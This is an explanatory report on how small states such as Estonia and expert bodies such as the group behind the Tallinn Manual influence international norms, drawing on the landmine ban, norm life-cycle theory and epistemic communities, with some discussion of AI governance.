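# How small states and expert hubs shape international norms for emerging technologies

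## What counts as a small state, an expert hub and an international norm?

An international norm is a shared standard of appropriate behaviour for states, whether or not it is legally binding. When a new technology appears, governments must decide which existing rules cover it and whether they need new ones. The states that build and use most of the technology usually have the most influence over those decisions.

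Estonia is a well-known exception. It had 1,360,745 inhabitants on 1 January 2026, fewer than the city of Munich, according to Statistics Estonia's *Estonia’s population declined for the second year in a row* (2026). Its capital hosts the cyber defence centre that produced the Tallinn Manual, the standard reference on how international law applies to cyber operations. A group of experts wrote the Manual, and no government had to approve it. Larger countries' lawyers read it, although Estonia had no means of making them do so.

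Some people now also look to small countries for rules on AI. Susan Perry, who holds a UNESCO chair in AI and human rights at the American University of Paris, wants strict rules and close supervision of compliance. In *Ученая* (2026), an interview with the Russian-language Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости, Perry expressed high hopes for small countries and said Estonia was ahead of the whole world in some respects.

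Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that a small number of private companies make many of the important decisions about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), including what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Chesterman adds that states keep strong powers over markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves, but Estonia has few such powers over an American or Chinese developer. Even if Estonia persuaded every government to approve a rule, those companies might not change what they do.

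### Small states and middle powers

Most scholars define a small state by its population. Most academic definitions set the limit at 10 or 15 million inhabitants, though some go as high as 30 million (Thorhallsson and Steinsson, 2017, *Small State Foreign Policy*). Other studies set it at 1 million or 1.5 million (Thorhallsson, 2018, *Studying small states*), and the lower of these limits would exclude Estonia.

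Three other countries active on technology norms show how much the definition of a small state depends on the cut-off. Singapore had 6.21 million people in June 2026, of whom 3.68 million were citizens, according to the Singapore government's *Overall Population* (2026). Switzerland had 9,127,100 permanent residents at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Statistical Office's *Population growth slowed slightly in 2025* (2026). At that year's growth rate of 0.8%, it would pass 10 million in eleven or twelve years, but crossing that line would hardly change what kind of country it is. The Netherlands, with 18.15 million people according to Statistics Netherlands' *Population growth slowed in the first half of 2026* (2026), exceeds the usual limits and counts as small only under the most generous one.

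Other scholars treat smallness as a relationship. On this view a small state is the weaker party in a lopsided relationship that it cannot change by itself. Thorhallsson gives the example of Denmark, which is weak beside Germany and strong beside Iceland. If Germany left the European Union, the whole European order would change, whereas a Danish exit would mainly affect Denmark. Thorhallsson has also proposed counting six kinds of size:

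- population and territory;
- control over that territory, and recognition by others;
- military and administrative capacity, including agreement at home on foreign policy;
- the economy;
- how people inside and outside the country perceive it;
- the ambitions of its leaders.

A government can do little about the size of its population, but it can work on its reputation and ambitions, as Estonia has done through much of its cyber policy.

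The most useful definition for questions about influence combines the two approaches: a small state has few people and resources relative to the states it deals with. Estonia, Singapore and Switzerland are small in this sense in any negotiation with the United States or China. The Netherlands is a borderline case, partly because of its population and partly because the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. This gives Dutch diplomats leverage in talks on AI that Estonian diplomats lack, so a Dutch success is weaker evidence of what Estonia could do.

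More than half of the members of the United Nations have fewer than 10 million people, according to Thorhallsson and Steinsson. The Forum of Small States, an informal group that Singapore has chaired since 1992, has 108 members, according to the Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Small States*. They would be a majority in the 193-member General Assembly if they voted together. But Thorhallsson and Steinsson explain that small states don't form a natural coalition, because on most subjects they have no common "small-state interests". Some do organise around particular negotiations. When talks on the UN's Pact for the Future became polarised in 2023, 55 of the Forum's members formed a separate group to argue for middle-ground positions. Even a united majority would have limited power, because most General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations.

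"Middle power" is a different label, and scholars of international relations dispute its meaning. It usually refers to states below the great powers that still have some military, economic or diplomatic weight. Writers on AI use it more narrowly. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) applies it to jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how companies deploy models, through their market, their regional standing or their own regulation. Population is not a criterion, so the sample includes Singapore and Switzerland alongside India, Brazil and Germany. France and Canada also qualify, because the models of their leading developers, Mistral and Cohere, fall below the study's training-compute threshold for frontier models. Singapore is therefore both a small state and an AI middle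 power, while India is only an AI middle power. Findings about middle powers do not necessarily apply to Estonia, which is not in the sample.

### Kinds of rule

People use "norm" for texts of very different legal force. The main kinds differ in whose agreement they need and in whom they bind.

| Kind of rule | Whose agreement it needs | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Each state that joins, normally by signing and then ratifying | The states that joined | Council of Europe convention on AI |
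| Customary international law | States in general, through their practice and legal beliefs | All states, except one that objected persistently while the rule was forming | Immunity of a serving head of state from foreign criminal courts |
| Voluntary norm | The governments that endorse it | Nobody in law | UN norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace |
| Technical standard | Members of a standards body, often national institutes that send company engineers | Nobody, until a law, contract or buyer requires it | ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI systems |
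| Expert manual | Only the experts who write it | Nobody | Tallinn Manual |

Signing a treaty usually signals a state's intent, and the state is bound only once it has ratified the treaty and the treaty has entered into force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Eighteen countries and the EU had signed by the time *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) was published, but as of March 2026 the convention did not yet bind any of them.

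Customary law is unwritten. It forms when states generally behave in a certain way (state practice) because they believe the law requires it (*opinio juris*), not merely out of habit or courtesy. A state that says nothing while a custom forms is usually bound by it. States carry out most cyber operations in secret and seldom explain them in legal terms, so lawyers have little state practice to examine. Expert statements therefore have more room to influence the law on cyber operations than, say, the law of diplomatic relations.

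Most international texts on AI are voluntary, and Chesterman describes the global response as "overwhelmingly non-binding". Membership is also uneven. In 2024 the United Nations found that only the seven G7 members had joined all seven of the most important initiatives, while a hundred states had joined none. Voluntary texts also differ in whom they address. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is addressed to governments and offers companies only ethical guidance. The code of conduct that the G7 governments agreed on in 2023 is meant to change how organisations that develop advanced AI behave. Since February 2025 companies have been able to publish reports on their conduct against that code through the OECD, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

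Technical standards that engineers wrote for voluntary use can acquire legal force, even in countries that had no part in writing them. This can happen because members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose.

An expert manual has the least formal authority of all. Its authors write in their own names and set out what they take the rules to be. In May 2025, the drafting committee of the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal specialists, provisionally adopted a draft on the status of such writing. *Subsidiary means for the determination of rules of international law* (2025) states that scholarly writing ("teachings") and the work of expert bodies can help to establish whether a rule exists and what it contains, but "are not a source of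 international law". A United Nations report by Charles Chernor Jalloh, the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, describes how judges use teachings to identify or interpret a rule but do not apply the teachings themselves as law.

The draft also lists what determines the weight of an expert text: the quality of its reasoning, the expertise of its authors, how far they agreed and how well they represent the world's legal systems. For expert bodies, the method of work and the selection of the experts also count. These factors are all fixed by the day of publication, but "the reception by States and other entities" also counts, so a manual can gain or lose legal weight for years afterwards depending on what governments do with it.

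Drafters of manuals therefore tend to insist that they are describing the law as it is (*lex lata*), not as they would like it to be (*lex ferenda*). The West Point Manual, a project on AI in warfare modelled on the Tallinn Manual, takes the same approach. NUS CIL's *AI Manual Workshop Event Report* (2026) records the manual's purpose as clarifying how existing law operates, not creating new law. This approach helps government lawyers, who can cite a manual and claim to be invoking duties that states have already accepted. It is harder to follow where there is little state practice to describe.

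### Expert hubs and their host states

An expert hub is a centre, commission or standing network of specialists that drafts rules, guidance or assessments for governments. The International Law Commission distinguishes private expert groups from expert bodies that states create or empower. Dividing hubs more finely, by their relation to their host, is more useful for judging what a small state has achieved through one.

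Some hubs are part of a government, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The government can direct the institute and is accountable for it, but official status does not guarantee authority over companies. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every AI evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its own findings.

Other hubs are international centres that a country hosts. The Tallinn centre is one, since Estonia shares its staffing and cost with the other member nations. The UN's disarmament research institute in Geneva is another. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), written there, examines how the voluntary norms for cyberspace could inform talks on military AI. Switzerland gains meetings and contacts from hosting the institute, but it does not decide what the institute publishes.

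A government can also fund an independent group and leave the drafting to it. For example, the Dutch foreign ministry helped fund the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, whose members proposed norms in their own names. The sponsor has less control over the text, but other governments may find it easier to accept because it does not come from a rival ministry.

Real organisations do not always fit these categories. NUS CIL, the Centre for International Law that hosted the West Point workshop, is part of the National University of Singapore, but the manual is a project of an institute at an American military academy. If the manual succeeds, Singapore will have contributed to that success, though nobody could say precisely how much.

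### Five levels of uptake

A norm can succeed in several senses, and its promoters have reasons to cite the most flattering one. This report therefore distinguishes five levels of uptake.

1. *Discussed.* Lawyers, officers and officials spent two days in Singapore in April 2026 on questions for the West Point Manual.
2. *Used in negotiations.* Vihul (2026), in *International Cyber Law Strategy for the UN Global Mechanism*, writes as the managing editor of the Tallinn Manual's second edition who also advised Estonia's delegation in UN cyber talks between 2014 and 2021.
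3. *Endorsed by states.* At a 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of about 80 states signed the recommendations, as Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported.
4. *Written into official rules.* The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to evaluate them.
5. *Followed by those whose conduct it targets.* Under the Montreal Protocol, which Chesterman calls arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history, manufacturers stopped making most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

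Attention is the easiest of these to measure but the least informative, because a government may cite a manual in order to reject it. Vihul's double role shows how the Manual's ideas could reach the negotiations, but evidence that they did would have to come from what the delegations proposed or agreed to.

Endorsement is stronger evidence, but a count of signatures gives Estonia the same weight as the United States. For many norms a few critical states matter more than the total, because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. Support can also fade after states endorse a norm. The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England led several governments to set up AI safety institutes. Chesterman notes that two years later the British and American institutes had new names, and the 2025 summit in Paris used "AI Action" in its title instead of "AI Safety".

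Official rules need the same scrutiny, because many of them are not binding. Schwab and colleagues checked twenty jurisdictions for four kinds of provision: systemic risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions, and serious incident reporting. Sixteen jurisdictions had at least three of the four, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU no jurisdiction placed a binding duty on a developer to evaluate its model.

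Norms don't always reach these levels in order. Companies may adopt a technical standard because customers ask for it, years before any government endorses it. Changed conduct is the hardest level to attribute to anyone's influence. A developer that tests its models for dangerous abilities may be following a norm, or it may be worried about lawsuits. Its report under the G7 code is its own account of what it does, and would not show what it would have done without the code.

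## How can small states and experts change what powerful states do?

A small state can seldom force a larger one to do anything and usually has little to offer in exchange, so it has to persuade other governments if it wants to influence norms. Political scientists have two main theories about this. One explains how a norm spreads from a few governments to most of them, and the other explains why officials sometimes let experts define a problem.

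### The life cycle of a norm

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the life of a successful norm into three stages. Different people promote the norm at each stage, for different reasons and by different means.

| Stage | Who acts | Main motives | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs, working through an organisation | Empathy, altruism, belief in the idea | Persuasion |
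| Cascade | States that already accept the norm, international organisations, campaign networks | Legitimacy, conformity, esteem | Pressure on other states, through praise, criticism and sometimes sanctions |
| Internalisation | Professions and government officials | Conformity, often without conscious choice | Training and habit |

Norm entrepreneurs are people, organisations or states that try to persuade others to accept a new norm. Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker, became one after the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and campaigned for the first Geneva Convention, which protected medical staff and the wounded. Military commanders were used to treating captured medics as spoils of war, so Dunant's group had to convince them that they could protect medics and still win.

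Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from. Dunant helped build a new one, but many others work through an existing body, whose staff affect which norms it promotes. At the World Bank, for example, many economists resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify the costs and benefits.

The cascade begins once enough states have accepted the norm. Other governments then adopt it even where nobody at home is campaigning for it. They want to look legitimate abroad and to their own citizens, and to belong to a group of states they respect. Leaders also care what others think of them. Votes for women spread this way. Twenty states had adopted women's suffrage by 1930, more than eighty years after the campaign began, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. New Zealand, Australia and Finland came first, and the United States and Britain followed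 ten to twenty years later.

A norm is internalised when people stop arguing about it. Few governments now debate whether women should vote, for example. Professions help norms become internalised because lawyers, doctors and soldiers learn values along with their technical skills and take those values into government jobs.

Many norms never get past the first stage. Finnemore and Sikkink offer two tentative hypotheses about the tipping point, where emergence ends and the cascade begins:

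- A norm rarely tips before about one-third of all states have adopted it.
- Critical states, without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose, matter more than numbers. A country that neither makes nor uses landmines is not critical to a landmine ban, however sincerely it supports one.

A state can also be critical because of its moral standing. South Africa under Nelson Mandela had this kind of influence on the landmine ban, especially among other African states.

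The one-third figure is a pattern in past cases, and Finnemore and Sikkink had no theory of why it should hold. It is also only a minimum, so reaching it doesn't guarantee that powerful states will follow. More than a third of the world's states have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has.

The content of a norm may also matter. Sikkink and the political scientist Margaret Keck argue that norms against bodily harm to innocent people spread especially well when the causal chain between an act and the injury is short. Other scholars add that a norm does better if it is clear and specific, or if its supporters can link it to a rule that people already accept. Richard Price, who has studied the bans on chemical weapons and landmines, doubts that content explains so much. He argues that chemical weapons are no more terrible than many weapons that states have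 never banned. Their association with poison, which states had already prohibited, helped sustain the ban, but campaigners had to make such connections themselves.

### The landmine ban

The campaign against anti-personnel landmines is the best-known case of smaller states and campaigners writing a rule about weapons without the great powers' agreement. It began after slower methods had failed. Governments spent three years revising the UN's rules on mines in talks that needed every state's consent (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). In 1996 they agreed on tighter limits, but campaigners wanted a complete ban.

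At a meeting in Ottawa in October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel mines outside the UN and sign it by the end of 1997. States that opposed a ban could stay away but not block it. Smaller states than Canada did much of the work. Austria's delegation had brought a draft treaty to the meeting, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* (Casey-Maslen, 2010). Austria sent the draft to governments around the world in November and revised it after they commented. Its third draft became the basis for the final negotiations in Oslo. Ten states formed a core group to support the process, including Austria, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, which each had fewer than 10 million people.

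Some governments negotiating the treaty on anti-personnel mines wanted detailed procedures for checking whether members complied, while others thought a clear prohibition was more important. Under the final text, members may never use, make, stockpile or transfer the mines, and they can't exempt themselves from any part of the treaty.

The numbers seem to fit the theory. Finnemore and Sikkink count 60 supporters by May 1997, about one-third of all states. In June, 97 states signed a declaration in Brussels supporting a comprehensive ban. Delegates adopted the treaty in September, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December.

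Finnemore and Sikkink mistakenly write that 124 states "ratified" the treaty that December. The treaty only opened for signature on 3 December, and only Canada, Ireland and Mauritius also ratified it that month, according to the Dutch government's treaty register, Verdragenbank's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*. Kenya and Zambia signed later in December, so 124 is probably the number of signatures by the end of the year. The treaty needed 40 ratifications to enter into force, and it did so on 1 March 1999. The cascade of late 1997 was therefore one of signatures, and most of the signatories ratified later.

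It is also unclear when the norm tipped. In December 1996, five months before Finnemore and Sikkink's date, 155 states voted for a General Assembly resolution urging governments to pursue a binding ban. None voted against it, and 115 states co-sponsored it. If a vote counts as support, the norm had passed the one-third mark before negotiations on the Austrian draft began. Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest that a treaty's entry into force can roughly indicate critical mass, which would move the date to March 1999. Because the threshold depends so much on how support is defined, it is less useful for predicting a norm's success than for describing it afterwards.

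The evidence on critical states is stronger, though it also complicates the theory. Britain and France, which both produced landmines, decided to support the treaty in mid-1997. Finnemore and Sikkink think this may have contributed to the rush of signatures. The United States supported a ban at first but then refused to join, and Russia and China also stayed out. The norm cascaded anyway, so a cascade needs only some of the critical states. But a ban on mines cannot fully achieve its purpose while some of the largest armies are free to use them.

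Even so, the treaty changed what many states did. Global Rift reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, which held more than 55 million mines. The norm also seems to have affected the United States. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) notes that after the 1990s the United States used such mines only once, in an isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and did not produce new ones. It transferred none until 2024, when it sent some to Ukraine. Some of this restraint may have had other causes, since American forces fought few wars in which they needed minefields. But the US government repeatedly had to explain why it would not join, and it usually cited the defence of South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink treat such explanations as evidence that a norm exists, because a government would otherwise have nothing to justify.

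### Why five members left

The treaty had 166 members in 2025, or 85% of the world's countries, according to Landmine Monitor (2025). Five of them had already given notice that they would leave. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Abramson describes these as the most exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lebanon has since joined, bringing membership to 162.

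All five countries border Russia and said they were responding to its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The treaty does not let a state withdraw during an armed conflict, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension either.

The loss of five of the 166 members hardly changes the total, but it is more serious by the critical-state test because these countries are among the most likely to use mines. Overton (2026) warns in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* that the purchase could harm civilians and weaken humanitarian protections. Finland destroyed about a million mines after it joined, so its membership had a practical effect. Lithuania and Poland also plan to produce mines.

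Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that many norms never complete the life cycle, but their model does little to explain why states would abandon a norm after a successful cascade. One possible explanation is that the five countries had followed others into the treaty. Estonia joined in 2004, and Finland and Poland only in 2012. If they joined mainly to belong to a group of like-minded states, they had less reason to stay once membership became a greater burden. Delval and Rogers (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *Legality and Reality*, a study from an Estonian think tank. They write that these governments began to reconsider after the 2022 invasion, citing legal, political and security concerns. A large enough threat could have driven out even a founding member. The withdrawals are consistent with both explanations, so they don't show which is right.

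The remaining members did little to discourage withdrawal. At their meeting in December 2025 they expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said this was too weak. Some delegations sympathised with the departing states' security concerns, and governments are hard to shame when many of their peers accept their reasons.

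American restraint was even easier to reverse, because no treaty had ever required it. In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, rescinded the previous administration's limits on mines, allowing American forces to use them anywhere in the world again.

Most members have stayed in the ban despite these reversals, and the governments that left felt obliged to give reasons, so the ban has not collapsed. The exits also did not cause the recent rise in casualties. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020, but the first withdrawals took effect only in the last week of that year. The lesson for norm entrepreneurs is that a norm most states follow in peacetime may still fail in the countries and conditions where it would restrain them most.

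### What small states can do

Small states start negotiations at a disadvantage, so Austria's role in the landmine treaty needs some explaining. They have fewer diplomats and less specialised knowledge, and can offer other governments little in return for a vote. Thorhallsson and Steinsson found that the small states with the most influence compensate in several ways.

Small states concentrate on a few issues. A great power has interests in almost every negotiation, but a small state can choose one or two and assign its best people to them for years. Thorhallsson and Steinsson call the result issue-specific power. The state's diplomats may know and care more about that subject than anyone else in the negotiations, even though the state is no stronger in general.

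Small states also build coalitions, usually around a shared aim. Multilateral organisations make this cheaper, because a country that cannot afford an embassy in every capital can meet almost every other government at the UN, under rules that also bind large members. The core group of states behind the landmine ban treaty went further by agreeing on the aim before inviting other governments to join.

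Small foreign ministries can be more flexible too. A diplomat from a small country often has wide freedom to negotiate and can reach the minister quickly, while a diplomat from a large country may have to wait for several departments to agree. This flexibility makes it easier to produce a draft early, as Austria did. But a ministry can be too small to benefit. Soon after independence, only two Tuvaluans working in Tuvalu had university degrees, according to a study that Thorhallsson and Steinsson cite.

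States can also gain influence through their reputation. Christine Ingebritsen's *Norm Entrepreneurs* (2002) describes the Scandinavian countries as militarily weak, economically dependent states that gained "social power" by promoting their view of a good society. They were credible on the environment, security and global welfare, the subjects Ingebritsen examined, partly because they followed their own advice. Sweden, Norway and Denmark all reached the UN's target for foreign aid, 0.7% of national income, in the 1970s. Their example also shows how little a good reputation can achieve by itself, since the United States has never reached the target in the decades since the UN adopted it in 1970.

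Other small states have drawn attention to their weakness. Jack Corbett, Xu Yi-chong and Patrick Weller (2019), in *Norm Entrepreneurship and Diffusion ‘From Below’ in International Organisations*, argue that small states gained special treatment from international organisations through a "competent performance of vulnerability". The vulnerability is real, but diplomats still have to show that their countries face unusual risks, did little to cause them, and can make good use of help. This approach won recognition and support, but it is less clear that it can change the conduct of large states. Small island countries led the campaign to include a 1.5°C limit on global warming in the 2015 Paris Agreement, which mentions the limit as an aim. Yet the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were higher in 2024 than in 2015.

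Tom Long, who studies relations between small states and great powers, has tried to specify when these strategies work. In *Small States, Great Power?* (2017), he distinguished three sources of power. A small state may have an asset of its own, such as a strategic location, or it may draw on a larger state's power by persuading that state to act, or gain power collectively through coalitions and institutions. In *A Small State's Guide to Influence in World Politics* (2022), he argues that a small state's chances depend on how far its aims differ from the great power's, how important the issue is to the great power's leaders, and how united those leaders are. A small state is most likely to succeed with a modest request on a minor issue. When the issue is important to the great power, the small state does better if officials there disagree, because it can then help one side of the argument.

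### The realist objection

Long's conditions come close to an older sceptical view. Realists, who explain international politics mainly by states' power and security interests, hold that small states get their way only when great powers are indifferent or already agree. John Mearsheimer's *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) argued that institutions largely reflect the distribution of power and have little independent effect on what states do. Governments keep most of their treaty commitments, but George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that this may be because governments rarely agree to do much that they would not have done anyway.

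Much of the history of the landmine ban fits this objection. Britain and France gave up a weapon they could do without. The United States, Russia and China wanted to keep their mines and did not join the treaty, and five of Russia's neighbours left it when they decided they needed mines again.

One way small states can influence a great power is by drafting a rule while it pays little attention, which lets them decide what the rule contains. The great power's officials may later find that their allies, their courts or their own lawyers already use the rule, making it harder to oppose. Small states could therefore shape the wording of a rule even if they could never have won an open contest over the subject.

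Another reply is that great powers do not always know what they want, because their leaders disagree and their interests in a new technology may be unclear. Realists tend to treat a state's preferences as settled before negotiations start, but Finnemore and Sikkink argue that activists often act strategically to change them. On this account, an agreement between a small state and a great power may itself result from persuasion.

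In some cases, the great power opposed what the small state wanted. Panama had fewer than two million people in 1973 when it brought the UN Security Council to Panama City to discuss the American-controlled canal. The United States vetoed a resolution that 13 of the 15 members supported, but four years later it signed treaties that transferred the canal to Panama at the end of 1999. Long, who has studied the campaign, attributes the result partly to Panama's success in turning a bilateral dispute into an international one. A realist could answer that the canal had lost much of its military value because the US Navy's largest carriers no longer fitted through it, but many American politicians still fought hard against the treaties.

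The objection therefore describes what usually happens, but it doesn't hold in every case. It also becomes impossible to disprove if any concession by a great power counts as proof that it never cared much. Researchers can avoid this problem by establishing what the great power wanted before the campaign began. A small state has a good claim to influence if a powerful government accepts a burdensome rule that it had opposed on the record, and no change in that government's security or economy would explain the shift.

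### Why governments listen to experts

Experts have an advantage over small states in this respect, because they often become involved before governments know what they want. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, calls an influential network of specialists an epistemic community. Its members may come from different professions, but they share four things:

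- values, which give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problem and which policies would help;
- tests of validity, meaning agreed ways to judge whether a claim is true;
- a policy aim, to which they apply their professional skills.

A whole profession usually does not qualify as an epistemic community under Haas's definition. Economists, for example, share many methods but disagree about what governments should do. Campaigners may not qualify either, because they can share values and a policy aim without having a common test for factual claims. Members do not have to be natural scientists. The definition could include a group of lawyers who agree on how to identify a legal rule and what they want governments to do with it.

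Such groups can gain influence when governments are uncertain. Haas describes problems where a government's success depends on what other governments do, and where any policy will have several effects that nobody can fully predict. Officials dealing with damage to the ozone layer, for instance, could not work out their national interest from experience or from a general wish for power and wealth. They needed someone to explain how the chemicals behaved and what would happen under different policies, and that explanation could determine what they thought their interest was.

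Officials don't always realise how little they understand, and Haas observes that they often look for help only after a crisis or shock. A crisis also makes leaders less sure who their allies will be or which policy will keep them in power, and established procedures may stop working. Sometimes experts cause the shock themselves by publishing a finding that reaches the news.

Advice has a more lasting effect once experts hold government posts, and modern governments have created many such posts. Haas cites figures of about 850 government ministries worldwide in 1950 and 2,500 in 1975, partly because the number of countries had doubled. Between 1972 and 1982, 118 countries set up agencies for the environment and natural resources.

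Haas's main example was the Mediterranean. In 1975 the coastal states adopted a joint plan to control pollution, with support from the UN Environment Programme. They did so even though several were political rivals and poorer countries such as Algeria feared that pollution controls would hold back their industry. Marine scientists and ecologists helped identify the pollutants and argued for broad controls, including on waste from factories and cities. They also persuaded governments to create new clean-up agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists, according to Finnemore and Sikkink's summary of Haas's research.

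These appointments changed the balance of influence inside governments. In *Do Regimes Matter?* (1989), Haas found that the plan's strongest supporters were the countries where experts had gained access to decisions. Algeria and Egypt moved from reluctance to support. France was the most powerful coastal state involved, but its power alone would not explain why support varied with the position of experts in each country. This comparison is better evidence than a single success story, although governments that were already becoming greener may also have been more willing to hire ecologists. It is also evidence of changes in policy, which do not guarantee a much cleaner sea.

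Haas accepted that the distribution of power strongly limits how far states will follow any network of experts. Earlier research on scientific advisers in the United States had found only slight and temporary effects on policy. When experts disagree, politicians tend to settle the question on political grounds. In the same journal issue, G. John Ikenberry studied the economists who helped plan the economic order after the Second World War, and concluded that experts could agree only in areas removed from intense political conflict.

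Later critics questioned whether the experts' knowledge was as independent as the theory required. In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), Karen Litfin argued that the science alone did not settle the ozone negotiations. Intermediaries, some of them in government agencies, selected and framed the findings, and people with different interests could interpret the same evidence differently. If Litfin is right, researchers should study the people who translate expert work for negotiators as well as the experts themselves.

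In *Rethinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Mai'a Davis Cross (2013) defended the idea of epistemic communities but argued that scholars had focused too much on scientists and on moments of uncertainty. Diplomats, military officers and other officials can also form these communities, and a strong community can persuade governments without waiting for a crisis. Its strength depends largely on its cohesion. Members are more likely to agree on a position if they went through similar selection and training, meet often and share professional norms. Including officials extends the theory to many more groups but makes it harder to test, because the experts' influence becomes difficult to separate from the government's own decision. Cohesive communities may also be less broad, since people with similar training often come from similar countries.

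### Conditions to test

Together, these theories suggest the conditions under which a norm from a small state or an expert hub is likely to affect powerful states. Each condition implies something researchers can look for.

1. Critical states have not settled their position when the proposal appears, because they are uncertain, divided or paying little attention. Governments that already have detailed positions should change them less.
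2. The experts agree with one another and have a shared way to test claims. Open disputes between rival groups should reduce their influence.
3. Experts or their allies hold posts in government. Countries where they do should adopt the norm sooner, or more fully, than similar countries where they do not.
4. A small state stays with the issue for years and finds partners. Its wording should then appear in other governments' proposals, as Austria's did in the landmine treaty.
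5. The norm is specific enough for outsiders to recognise a breach. If they cannot see the conduct or agree on what counts as a violation, criticism should have little effect.
6. Supporters include some of the states whose conduct the norm is meant to change. Without them, even a large majority should produce many endorsements and little change in conduct.
7. Somebody can influence the companies involved, if companies control the conduct. These theories are mainly about states, though Finnemore and Sikkink mention campaigners who put pressure on McDonald's directly over its sandwich packaging. Otherwise a government with power over the companies has to turn the norm into a rule for them.
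8. States keep following the norm when it becomes costly. Compliance in quiet years is weak evidence, because a government may simply have had no reason to break the rule.

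## How did Estonia become a centre for cyber law, and how was the Tallinn Manual written?

In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial from the centre of Tallinn to a military cemetery. Riots broke out, and for about three weeks attackers tried to knock Estonian websites offline, mostly with distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which thousands of computers flood a site with requests until it stops responding. *The Tallinn Manuals and the Making of the International Law* (Tanodomdej, 2019) reports that the attacks disabled parliament's email server and the websites of every ministry, two major banks and several political parties, and disrupted card payments and cash machines. The banks' outages lasted hours, not days, so Tanodomdej exaggerates in saying that the whole nation came to a halt.

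Estonia was unusually exposed because so much of its public life had moved online. An article from the American Academy in Berlin points out that a small country can't afford many public servants, so digital services were partly a way to manage with fewer staff. In March 2007, weeks before the attacks, Estonia had held the world's first national parliamentary election with internet voting.

Estonian ministers blamed Russia for the attacks, but Russia denied involvement, and an Estonian court convicted only one person, a local student, whom it fined. Nobody could say with confidence whether the attacks, if a state had directed them, breached Estonia's sovereignty or even counted as an armed attack that would oblige its NATO allies to help. No treaty dealt directly with cyber warfare, and governments had said little about how older rules might apply to it.

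### The Tallinn centre

Estonia had proposed a cyber defence centre in 2004, the year it joined NATO, and the alliance had approved the concept in 2006. The attacks the following year made the plan more urgent. Seven countries founded the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn in May 2008, and NATO accredited it that October.

Lawyers had been discussing cyber operations for about a decade by then. According to Schmitt's *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare*, the US Naval War College convened the first major legal conference on the subject in 1999, but most of these lawyers turned their attention to terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The cyber attacks on Estonia, and others on Georgia during its 2008 war with Russia, revived their interest.

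In September 2009 a small group met in Tallinn, decided that a manual was worth writing and sketched a table of contents. The Centre then invited a larger International Group of Experts to draft it. The experts had several earlier manuals as models. Private groups of lawyers had been restating the laws of war since the Oxford Manual of 1880, and more recent groups had covered naval warfare (the San Remo Manual of 1994) and air and missile warfare (a Harvard manual of 2009). Government lawyers therefore already knew how to use this kind of book.

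The group published the first Tallinn Manual in 2013. Its 95 rules covered only the most serious cyber operations, those that amount to a use of force or take place during an armed conflict. The second edition, published in 2017, has 154 rules and also covers peacetime operations, which are far more common. A second group of experts wrote Rules 1 to 67, which deal with subjects such as sovereignty, state responsibility, human rights and space law. Nearly all the remaining rules come from the first Manual, with new numbers and some changes.

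### The experts

The Centre appointed Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College and a former US Air Force lawyer, to direct the project. Tanodomdej reports that Schmitt had full discretion to choose the other experts, and that neither Schmitt nor the Manuals explain how he chose them. He picked academics, serving and retired military lawyers, and technical specialists. Many held senior government posts, but *International Law in Cyberspace* (Schmitt, 2012) stresses that all took part in a personal capacity.

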